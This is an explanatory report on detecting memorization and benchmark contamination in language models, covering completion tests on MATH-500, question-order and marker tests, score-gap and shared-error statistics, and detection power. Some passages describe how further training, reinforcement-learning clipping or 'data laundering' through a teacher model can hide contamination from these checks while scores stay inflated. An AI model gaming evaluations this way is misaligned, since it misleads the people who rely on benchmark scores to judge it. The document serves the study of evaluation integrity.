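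In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also report tracing this behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes independent discovery plausible, because it shows that the model can find such a pattern without having read about it, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from memory. A model that had stored something about the Copenhagen results might focus more on that enzyme and still respond to the repeats. The agent's literature search could not have found the Copenhagen work, because it was not in the literature when the agent searched.

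The coincidence is less surprising if fewer such systems remain to be discovered. Suppose 50 laboratories each have one unpublished system, and each of these systems, like Claude's, is equally likely to be any of 500. The chance that at least one laboratory has the same system as Claude is about 10%. If only 50 systems are conspicuous enough for anyone to notice, the chance rises to 64%. The totals of 500 and 50 systems are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Many scientists now use chatbots, so it would not be very surprising if the matching laboratory had also used Claude.

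Independent discovery is the more likely explanation on the public evidence, mainly because a capable system could find the pattern in the DNA. But that judgment relies heavily on Anthropic's own account of its training data and its search.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The Copenhagen team could provide its dated notes, chats with Claude, account type, and privacy settings. Anthropic could provide the full transcripts of all 949 sessions, every draft of the brief, any unreported earlier searches, and the logs of who had opened users' chats. An auditor trusted by both sides could compare these records without publishing either team's work.

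The dates alone might settle the question. If the team first described the repeats to Claude after the model's training data were final, the model cannot have learned about them from those chats. If the description came earlier, the auditor could search the training data for it, including paraphrases. The drafts of the brief would show whether anyone had steered the agents toward this enzyme or the DNA beside it. The transcripts would show whether the agents gave it unusual attention before the data justified it.

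Anthropic could also run two experiments. In the first, it would insert invented repeats beside other enzymes in the database and rerun the search. If the agents reported the invented repeats about as readily as they had reported ART, memory would not be needed to explain the discovery. In the second, it would ask the model, without showing it the DNA, for details that appear in the Copenhagen team's chats but not in any published paper. For comparison, it would also ask for equally specific details from other laboratories that had never shared them with Claude. If the model did clearly better on the Copenhagen details, it would almost certainly have learned them from the team.

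## Completing benchmark questions from their opening words

Checking whether a model has memorized a benchmark question is easier than checking whether it has memorized an unpublished finding, because the question's exact wording is public. A tester gives the model the first part of the question as plain text, lets it continue, and compares the result with the real ending. The tester needs only a model that will continue unfinished text, not its training data or token probabilities.

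In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. One problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem exactly and then solved it. Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different problem about divisors.

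### Exact match and ROUGE-L

Exact match counts a completion only if it reproduces the whole ending. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (words in the completion + words in the real ending)

This is almost the same calculation as percent melodic identity, with words in place of notes.

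Suppose the question is "How many positive integers less than 100 are divisible by both 4 and 6?" and the model is given the first eight words. The real ending has six words.

| Completion | LCS | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| divisible by both 4 and 6? | 6 | 1.00 | Yes |
| divisible by both 4 and 9? | 5 | 0.83 | No |
| divisible by both 3 and 5? | 4 | 0.67 | No |
| multiples of 7? | 0 | 0.00 | No |

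Some testers treat a ROUGE-L of 0.75 or more as a sign of memorization. The second completion would meet that threshold, although changing the 6 to a 9 changes the answer from 8 to 2. A model could also write most of those words without having seen the question.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in six benchmarks. The table shows how often two of the models reproduced the rest exactly. AMC and AIME are American school mathematics contests. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after Qwen2.5.

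| Problem set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the questions exactly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included web pages, such as GitHub repositories, that store the problems with their solutions.

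The two AIME rows are the best-matched comparison, because they come from the same contest one year apart. The model completed six problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If the year made no difference, the chance that all six would come from 2024 is about 1%. MATH-500 has no similarly matched set, but Llama's results give a rough idea of how many questions a model can complete by guessing. Even if all 19 of Llama's matches were guesses, the same rate would explain only 19 of Qwen2.5-Math's 273. A model that specializes in mathematics may guess better than Llama, but it would have to guess correctly about 14 times as often to explain all 273 matches.

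### Recalling a question and knowing its answer

A model can reproduce a question without having memorized the answer. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 80% of each AIME 2024 problem, it completed 17 of the 30 exactly but answered only four correctly, the same number as when it was given the full text.

A correct answer to a truncated question doesn't prove that the model memorized the answer, because it may have recalled the missing words and then solved the problem in the ordinary way. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% with the full text.

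In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the model completed the text of an AIME 2024 problem about triples of whole numbers that add up to 300. It then wrote a program to search for the valid triples and reported the program's output as 601, which is the correct answer. The model had no way to run the program, and there are about 45,000 triples to check, so it had probably memorized the answer or a worked solution.

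Contamination can also raise a model's score without enabling it to recite the questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took half the questions from each of six benchmarks, had a stronger model write solutions, and added the questions and solutions to the fine-tuning data. The contaminated model averaged 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned without them. Yet a completion test barely distinguished the questions the model had trained on from the other half, with an AUC of 0.53.

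This is probably because Wang and colleagues trained the model to predict only the solutions, with the questions given as input. Developers often fine-tune models this way, so a completion test is much better suited to finding questions that appeared in a model's training data as ordinary web text.

### Gains from random rewards

The MATH-500 result mattered because many researchers were using Qwen2.5 to study reinforcement learning. Usually, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, although random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Llama and OLMo 2 gained little from random rewards or got worse.

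Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards helped Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it had memorized. To test this, they generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

This evidence is weakened by the poor match between the arithmetic problems and MATH-500. The arithmetic problems have no words to interpret, and their answers often run to many decimal places. Training with random rewards might fail to improve scores on them for reasons unrelated to memory. New competition problems of similar difficulty to MATH-500 would have been a better control.

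Much of the gain from random rewards may also have come from learning a format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues wrapped each problem in chat markers, and 72.2% when they left the markers out. This 21.6-point difference nearly equals the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly brought the model up to the score it already had without the markers, and took this as a sign of recall. But a model that solves problems without recalling the answers could also do badly in an unfamiliar format and recover with practice.

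Other researchers explain the gains without contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), for instance, attributes them to how training changes the spread of the model's probabilities. It also argues that its training problems were not contaminated, because they do not appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Their absence from that list does not settle whether the model had seen the test problems.

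*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a more informative experiment, in which models were trained with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Adding the instruction "Solve the math problem" to those prompts made a large difference to the final accuracy of a partly trained OLMo 2, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts contained no real problems, so random rewards can apparently strengthen a general way of working that the instruction brings out.

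Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the random-reward gains an open question, which seems right. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 was trained on much of MATH-500, but not that this caused the gains. Either way, a higher MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5 is no longer good evidence that a training method teaches reasoning. This affects a lot of research. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

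In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) still consider reinforcement learning effective. They recommend that researchers use completion tests to screen benchmarks for contamination, and treat gains in reasoning as provisional until they have done the screening.

### How often the test is wrong

In November 2026, Abhishek Anand of Meta published *How Much Is Left Matters*, an audit of the test's errors. Anand tested seven open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters: two each from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, and one Olmo 3 model. The R1-Distill models are versions of Qwen2.5-Math that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning.

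Anand gave each of seven models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of every MATH-500 problem. The controls were 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. The 2026 contest took place after all the models came out, but the 2025 problems may have been in the training data for Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

Exact match produced no false positives when models were given 40% or 60% of a problem's text. At 80%, it wrongly flagged 8.6% of the 420 combinations of model and problem, and 6.2% of those from AIME 2026 alone. A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.75 wrongly flagged 2.1% of combinations at 60% and 13.1% at 80%. Many AIME problems end with a request such as "Find m+n", which is often all that remains after 80% of the text. A model that has read that the answer is a fraction m/n can easily supply this request.

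The finding of no false positives at 60% is less certain than it looks. Anand's upper limit of 0.9% for the true rate assumes that the 420 combinations of model and problem are independent. But all seven models were tested on the same 60 problems, and a predictable ending could produce false positives in all of them. If only the 60 problems are treated as independent, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Wu and colleagues also found no exact matches at 60% on 100 LiveMathBench problems, which is reassuring.

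AIME problems also tend to be longer than MATH-500 problems, so giving a model the same percentage of the text leaves it more words to complete. When the model is given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the share of problems with a ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 depends heavily on how many words remain.

| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
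| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| 9–14 | 162 | 22.8% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| 15–24 | 105 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Endings of eight words or fewer produced 49% to 73% of all flags, depending on the model. Some of these flags may be correct, because short endings are also easier to remember. A model that gets each word of a memorized text right 97% of the time would complete an eight-word ending 78% of the time and a 25-word ending 47%. But the table shows a much steeper decline. Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words to complete and giving the model no more than 60% of the text.

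Length may also explain why Qwen2.5-Math completed so little of Minerva Math, an older set that it could have seen. When the model is given the first 60% of a question, the remaining text is typically 22 words long in Minerva Math and 11 in MATH-500.

### The prediction that failed

Before running the main experiment, Anand registered four predictions about the results at 60%:

- Every model would complete endings of up to eight words more often than endings of 15 or more, and Olmo 3 would do so at least three times as often. This was correct.
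- At least 30% of the flags would disappear after an adjustment for wording that many problems share. Only 21% of the 384 flags did.
- Exact match would flag at most one of the 30 AIME 2026 problems for any model. It flagged none.
- After the same adjustment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would have more flags than Olmo 3. It did, with 19.6% of MATH-500 against 6.0%.

For the adjustment, Anand compared each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length. Anand kept a flag only if the completion was more similar to the ending of its own problem than to 99% of the other endings. This should remove matches on stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data.

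The failed prediction shows that stock phrases are not the main problem. Most of the short endings are predictable from the question itself, for example when the last words repeat a quantity that the question has already defined, so endings from other problems are poor controls for this predictability.

### Other models on the same question

Another model's attempt to complete the same question is a better control. If several unrelated models can complete it, the ending is probably easy to guess. Anand therefore counted a flag as specific to a model only if that model's ROUGE-L was at least 0.75 and the median for models from other families was below 0.5. The table gives the results for MATH-500 at 60%.

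| Model | Exact match | ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 | Specific to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.8% | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 4.4% | 14.6% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 3.0% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.2% | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

About half of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's flags remain after adjustment, compared with a fifth or less for every model outside the Qwen2.5 family. The remaining share hardly depends on how much of the question the model is given. It rises from 9.8% with 40% of the question to 12.0% with 80%, while the unadjusted rate almost triples, from 13.0% to 35.8%.

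Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has nearly seven times as many specific flags as Olmo 3 on MATH-500 at 80%, and memorization is a much more likely explanation than skill at guessing how problems end. On the unseen AIME problems at 80%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched eight of the 60 endings exactly and Olmo 3 matched seven, a difference far too small to explain the gap on MATH-500.

The 11.4% figure is probably an underestimate. Four of the five models in the comparison group for Qwen2.5 are also Qwen models and may have learned many of the same problems. Comparing models cannot detect a question that most of them have memorized, so a model with a low specific rate may still have memorized benchmark questions.

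### Contamination that later training hides

Anand points out that the completion test may have missed contamination in the R1-Distill models. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly, but the R1-Distill model built on it completed only 2.6%, even though fine-tuning did not change the original model's training data.

Wu and colleagues showed the same thing more directly with Qwen3 by testing both versions in the same way. The base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, and the version with further training completed 7.4%. Both scored 74.0% when they saw the full problems. Testing only the second version would miss most of the evidence, though that version's score could still benefit from what the base model had learned.

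Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also hide contamination from other tests. Before this stage, a test based on the probability of the model's own answers could partly distinguish the contaminated questions from the rest, with an AUC of 0.75. The AUC fell to 0.61 after 64 steps of reinforcement learning on clean problems, and to 0.51, no better than guessing, after 156 steps. The model still benefited from the contamination after 64 steps, scoring 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no contamination.

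They traced the effect to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can move the model's probabilities. When they removed the rule, the AUC stayed at 0.73. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not hide the contamination either. A developer following a standard recipe could therefore hide contamination by accident.

Reasoning models also cause a practical problem. Wang and colleagues had to give their models 80% of each question, because with less text the models began answering the question instead of completing it. Anand found that even exact match often fails when the prompt is that long.

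The effect of contamination can also fade and return. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted benchmark answers into a model's training data between four and 144 times. More copies raised the score more, but later training weakened the effect. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) reports that the gap between contaminated and clean models nearly vanished after more training on fresh text, and that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning then restored as much as four points of it. A test partway through training could therefore miss contamination that later inflates the score.

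The test's false negative rate is hard to measure even for Olmo 3, whose training data are public. The data are not indexed for searching, so Anand searched those of its predecessor, OLMo 2, and a separate collection of web text. Of the MATH-500 problems long enough to check, 53% had a 15-word passage in the OLMo 2 data. Olmo 3 completed one of the 28 problems found in the web collection and 16 of the 163 found in neither. These results give no sign that exposure made completion more likely, but 28 problems are too few to rule out a modest effect, and Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark questions from the later stages of training. Repeating the test on OLMo 2 would avoid the need for proxy data and the uncertainty about what the developers removed.

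A model can benefit from contamination without being trained on the benchmark itself. *Data Laundering* (2024) describes training a "teacher" model on the test questions and then training a "student" to imitate the teacher on other, legitimate data. The student's benchmark score rises, and its developer may not know that the teacher was trained on the test. A completion test would probably not detect this, because the student has not memorized the questions.

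## Testing a whole benchmark for contamination

A model may have trained on a benchmark even if it cannot recite any of the questions. Each question then provides only weak evidence, but a tester can sometimes show that the model saw the benchmark by combining the evidence from hundreds of questions.

### The order of the questions

Most benchmarks are distributed as files that list the questions in a fixed order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses that order as evidence of contamination. If the creators shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that never saw the file would assign the published order a higher probability than another order only by chance. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so assign the published order a higher probability.

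The tester joins the questions into one long text, calculates its probability under the model, and does the same for many random shuffles of the questions. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffles, so the p-value formula from the conformal test applies, with shuffles in place of controls. The training-order test of Kuditipudi and colleagues uses the same reasoning, but its random order comes from the developer. The tester needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights or training data.

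Very low p-values take too long to reach this way, since a p-value of one in a billion requires about a billion shuffles. Oren and colleagues' faster version splits the file into blocks and shuffles the questions within each one. For each block, the tester calculates how much the model prefers the published order:

advantage = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

For an unseen file, the advantages should average about zero. A t-test checks whether the average is too high to be chance:

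t = average advantage / (standard deviation of the advantages / √number of blocks)

For example, 50 blocks with an average advantage of 2 and a standard deviation of 5 give a t of 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.003.

To find out how often a test set must appear in the training data for the test to detect it, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten shuffled test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

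They then tried four open models on well-known benchmarks. The lowest of the 31 p-values was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If none of the models had seen any of the benchmarks, the chance of at least one result that low would be about 3%, so the result suggests contamination but is far from proving it.

The test gives false positives if the published order was never random. A file may have numbered questions, near-duplicates side by side, or questions grouped by passage, and any competent model will assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one. This happened with MMLU, a collection of 57 multiple-choice tests. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files because the test flagged them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for a model trained only on medical papers.

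The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the models it tried. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, contains several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, a low p-value is weak evidence that a model was trained on the benchmark. Running the test on a model trained before the benchmark was released would show how much of the effect comes from the file itself. Oren and colleagues would prefer that benchmark creators shuffle their questions and say so publicly.

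The test also misses contamination that does not preserve the order of the questions. The training data may contain the questions on separate web pages or in a shuffled copy.

### Planted markers

A benchmark's creators can also plant a marker, a string that nobody would write by accident, and check later whether a model can reproduce it. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, attaches one to every private item but leaves it out of the public items, which are used to measure false positives. The marker ends in six characters that appear to be random hexadecimal digits. A model that had never seen them would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of guessing all six.

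Even with coincidence ruled out, a model that reproduces the marker may not have seen the private items. Morla and colleagues intend the marker to reveal leaks of those items, but they also printed it in their paper and their public code repository, and the model may have learned it there. A marker that appeared only in the private items would be much better evidence of a leak.

A model's failure to reproduce a marker is almost no evidence that it wasn't trained on the benchmark. Someone may have copied the questions without the marker, or the developer may have removed it before training. The model may also have seen the marker too few times to memorize it, since random characters are hard to learn from one or two exposures.

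### Comparing scores on old and new questions

A model that memorized a benchmark's answers should do worse on new questions of the same kind. Testers can check for this by comparing its score on the benchmark with its score on fresh or reworded questions. They need only the model's outputs to do this.

If the new questions are harder, a model can score lower on them without having memorized the old ones. Suppose a model gets 80% on the old set and 65% on the new one. If clean models that get 65% on the new set typically get 79% on the old one, the difference in difficulty accounts for about 14 of the 15 points, leaving only one that memorization might explain.

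Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, built this correction into a statistical test. They score a group of reference models on both sets and fit a curve that matches percentiles, so that a model with a median score on the new questions is expected to have a median score on the old ones. The estimated effect of contamination is:

excess = score on the benchmark − score that the curve predicts from the new questions

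They recalculate the excess on many random resamples of the models and questions to estimate how much it varies by chance. In their illustration, a model gets 72% on the benchmark and 60% on the new questions, a raw gap of 12 points. The reference models scored lower on the benchmark than on the new questions, so the curve predicts a benchmark score of only 37%. The excess is therefore 35 points, most of which is missing from the raw gap because it doesn't account for difficulty.

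Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated 61 models through fine-tuning. Tests using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo detected contamination in 60 of them. Tests using reworded versions of the old questions detected it in 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording. The estimated excess score was typically more than twice as large with new questions as with reworded ones, because a model that has learned an answer can often still give it when the wording changes.

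A score gap does not always mean that a model copied. Microsoft's small Phi-2 model had an excess of 39 points on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, when the comparison set was another benchmark, MathQA. But GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, whereas MathQA required an immediate single-letter answer. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap, since Phi-2's training concentrated on reasoning. Phi-2 had no significant excess when the comparison set was new questions in GSM8K's own format.

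Selection can also create a gap. If someone tries thousands of variants of a model and publishes the one with the best benchmark score, they will tend to pick one that got lucky, and the luck will not carry over to new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues count this as contamination because the score is still misleading, but it is not copying, since it can happen even if the model has never seen any of the benchmark's questions.

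Contaminated reference models make the test less sensitive. If every model has memorized a tenth of the benchmark, the curve's expected scores already include the resulting gain.

A more recent experiment had much larger gaps. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text and up to 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 is drawn from. Some of these models scored close to 100% on the original questions but fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers. Those models had no mathematical ability. A capable model's score would fall less, because it could solve some of the altered questions and recognize others.

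### Shared wrong answers

Examiners have long used shared mistakes to detect copying. Two students who know the material will give the same right answers, but a question usually has several possible wrong answers, so students working independently are less likely to choose the same one.

The K-index measures how surprising the shared mistakes are. Suppose the suspected source answered W questions incorrectly, and the suspected copier chose the same wrong option on w of them. Let q be the chance that an innocent student with the copier's overall score would match the source on one of those questions. The index is the chance of at least w matches without copying:

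K = sum from k = w to W of C(W, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)^(W − k)

C(W, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from W. A vendor's guide to the method, *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, gives the example of a source with 20 wrong answers and a copier who shares 18 of them. If q is one third, K is about 1 in 4.4 million.

In the simulations in Sotaridona and Meijer's *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, the false positive rate stayed below the chosen limit. But a limit suitable for one suspicious pair is far too loose for searching a whole exam. An exam with 1,000 candidates has 499,500 pairs, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 500 false accusations. According to Lewis and Thayer's *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (1998), the Educational Testing Service therefore bases its cut-off on the Bonferroni correction.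 The index relies on shared mistakes, so it can't detect a student who copies from a perfect paper.

Shared mistakes could suggest that one language model trained on another's answers, or that both learned from the same flawed source. But independently built models also make the same mistakes very often.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the rate by only about two percentage points.

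Agreement can be even higher on specialized material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table applies the K-index formula to 20 questions that two models both got wrong, using different values for the chance of a match on each question.

| Chance of a match on each question | Chance of at least 18 matches |
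|---|---|
| 33% (random choice) | 1 in 4.4 million |
| 60% (average on HELM) | 1 in 280 |
| 87% (Colombian law) | 1 in 2 |

The same 18 matches can therefore be anything from overwhelming evidence to almost none. Even these figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, and some pairs of unrelated models agree much more often than average.

Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activations of 15 open models to work out which claims each treated as true. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If two models each treat 10% of false claims as true and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.26, both will be wrong about 3.3%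 of them.

Models can choose the same wrong answer without contamination. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of them, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Models can also favor particular letters. If two models each put 60% of their wrong answers under C and split the rest evenly between two other letters, their wrong answers will match 44% of the time even if their choices don't depend on the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions and counting how often the models' answers still match. This is a better baseline than assuming random choice. Letter preferences probably explain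 little of the agreement among strong models, though. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found a clear effect among 24 models, but it came mainly from one very small model.

Shared errors can still be convincing when the overlap is extreme. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, or all but about four of some 3,100. Two closely related Llama models matched on only 97%. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the Google and Writer models, but a common origin or a mix-up in the leaderboard's data is much more plausible than coincidence.

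Mistakes in the answer key might be the most useful shared errors for detecting contamination. If one model repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers on questions that equally capable models answer correctly, it has probably seen the key. The tester would need enough such questions to rule out coincidence.

### How little exposure can a test detect?

When a test finds no contamination, there may be none, or the test may be too weak to detect it. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects contamination when it is present. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) worked out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* how power depends on the share of questions the model has seen, the number of questions tested, and how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions.

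Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a test flags 2% of unseen questions and 50% of seen ones. For a clean model, the test should flag about 10 questions, with a standard deviation of about 3. To keep the false positive rate for the whole benchmark at or below 5%, a tester has to require at least 16 flags before calling a model contaminated.

| Questions seen in training | Expected flags | Chance of at least 16 flags |
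|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% |
| 5 (1%) | 12 | 17% |
| 15 (3%) | 17 | 67% |
| 25 (5%) | 22 | 95% |

The test will almost always detect 5% exposure but will usually miss 1%, even though it catches half of the seen questions. If it caught only 10% of them, it would be unlikely to detect even 5% exposure.

Shihab and colleagues give a quick approximation for the smallest share that a test can detect with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate:

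smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e × √number of questions)

Here e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen questions. In the example, e is (0.50 − 0.02)/0.14, or 3.4, and the smallest detectable share is about 3.2%, or 16 questions. This share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Detecting 1% exposure would take more than 5,000 questions, about ten times as many as the benchmark contains.

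The approximation is too optimistic. With 16 seen questions, the real chance of at least 16 flags is about 72%, not 80%, partly because the number of flags varies more when some of the questions are seen. Shihab and colleagues found the same problem in nine experiments with well-matched controls, though most of those experiments called for far fewer questions than this example. When they tested as many questions as the formula gave, the power was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the actual test on known seen and unseen questions worked better. It gave a number of questions for eight of the nine experiments, and testing that many resulted in power between 78.5% and 92%.

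The test's sensitivity also depends on the form in which the model saw the benchmark. One study trained a small Pythia model on four copies of each of 200 questions, then compared its behavior on those questions with its behavior on similar unseen ones. The difference was largest when the model had trained on the exact text. Paraphrasing reduced it by about 30%, and training on the answers alone left no detectable difference. A developer whose training data contained only a list of the answers could therefore pass this test.

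All of these calculations require some questions the model is known to have seen and some it is known not to have seen. Outsiders testing a closed model rarely have either, so they cannot tell how much contamination a negative result rules out. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right conclusion.

### How much contamination raises scores

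Evidence that a model saw a benchmark does not show that its score is misleading. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how contamination affects scores. They trained models from scratch with known numbers of copies of questions from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, and kept 10,000 similar questions out of the training data for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

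| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points to the smallest model's score and more than 15 to the largest model's. The question-order test could not have detected this contamination, because the researchers inserted each question separately at a random place in the training data.

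These models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. Developers now often train for much longer, and the extra data can erase the effect of contamination. When Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions early in a longer training run, the smallest model eventually did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. They also showed four copies of four benchmarks to a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

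Copies of benchmark questions raised scores more when they were spread evenly through training than when they were concentrated at the beginning or the end. Copies on many web pages would probably be spread evenly too, so the rapid forgetting in the OLMo experiment may understate how long ordinary contamination lasts.

Contamination affects scores differently on benchmarks that require a written solution. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with MATH, ten or fewer copies hardly changed the scores, while about 100 copies brought them close to the maximum. A multiple-choice score can improve as soon as the right option becomes slightly more probable than the others, but these models could get a MATH problem right only by reproducing a solution that might run to hundreds of tokens. Even one copy made the solutions noticeably more probable, however, so a test that uses token probabilities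 may detect contamination that has not yet affected the score.

Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling also reduced the benefit of contamination. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little contamination. A single unlikely token can make a model depart from a memorized solution, and a model that cannot do mathematics cannot then work out the answer itself.

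The largest model in this experiment had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost no MATH problems without having trained on them. A much more capable model might need to remember only part of a solution to get past a difficult step, in which case fewer than 100 copies in its training data could raise its score. Such a model might also recover from a wrong token by working out the rest of the solution, so a stable score under random sampling would be weak evidence that it had not seen the questions.

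## Copied and independently derived dangerous content

A dangerous answer can do the same harm whether a model recites it or works it out. The difference matters for prevention, because removing a few documents from the training data may stop a model from reciting the answer but not from deriving it. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove much of the underlying science as well, or rely on other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse.

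A model might also combine harmless facts from many documents into something dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. Earlier research suggests that models can infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training data.

### Training without hazardous text

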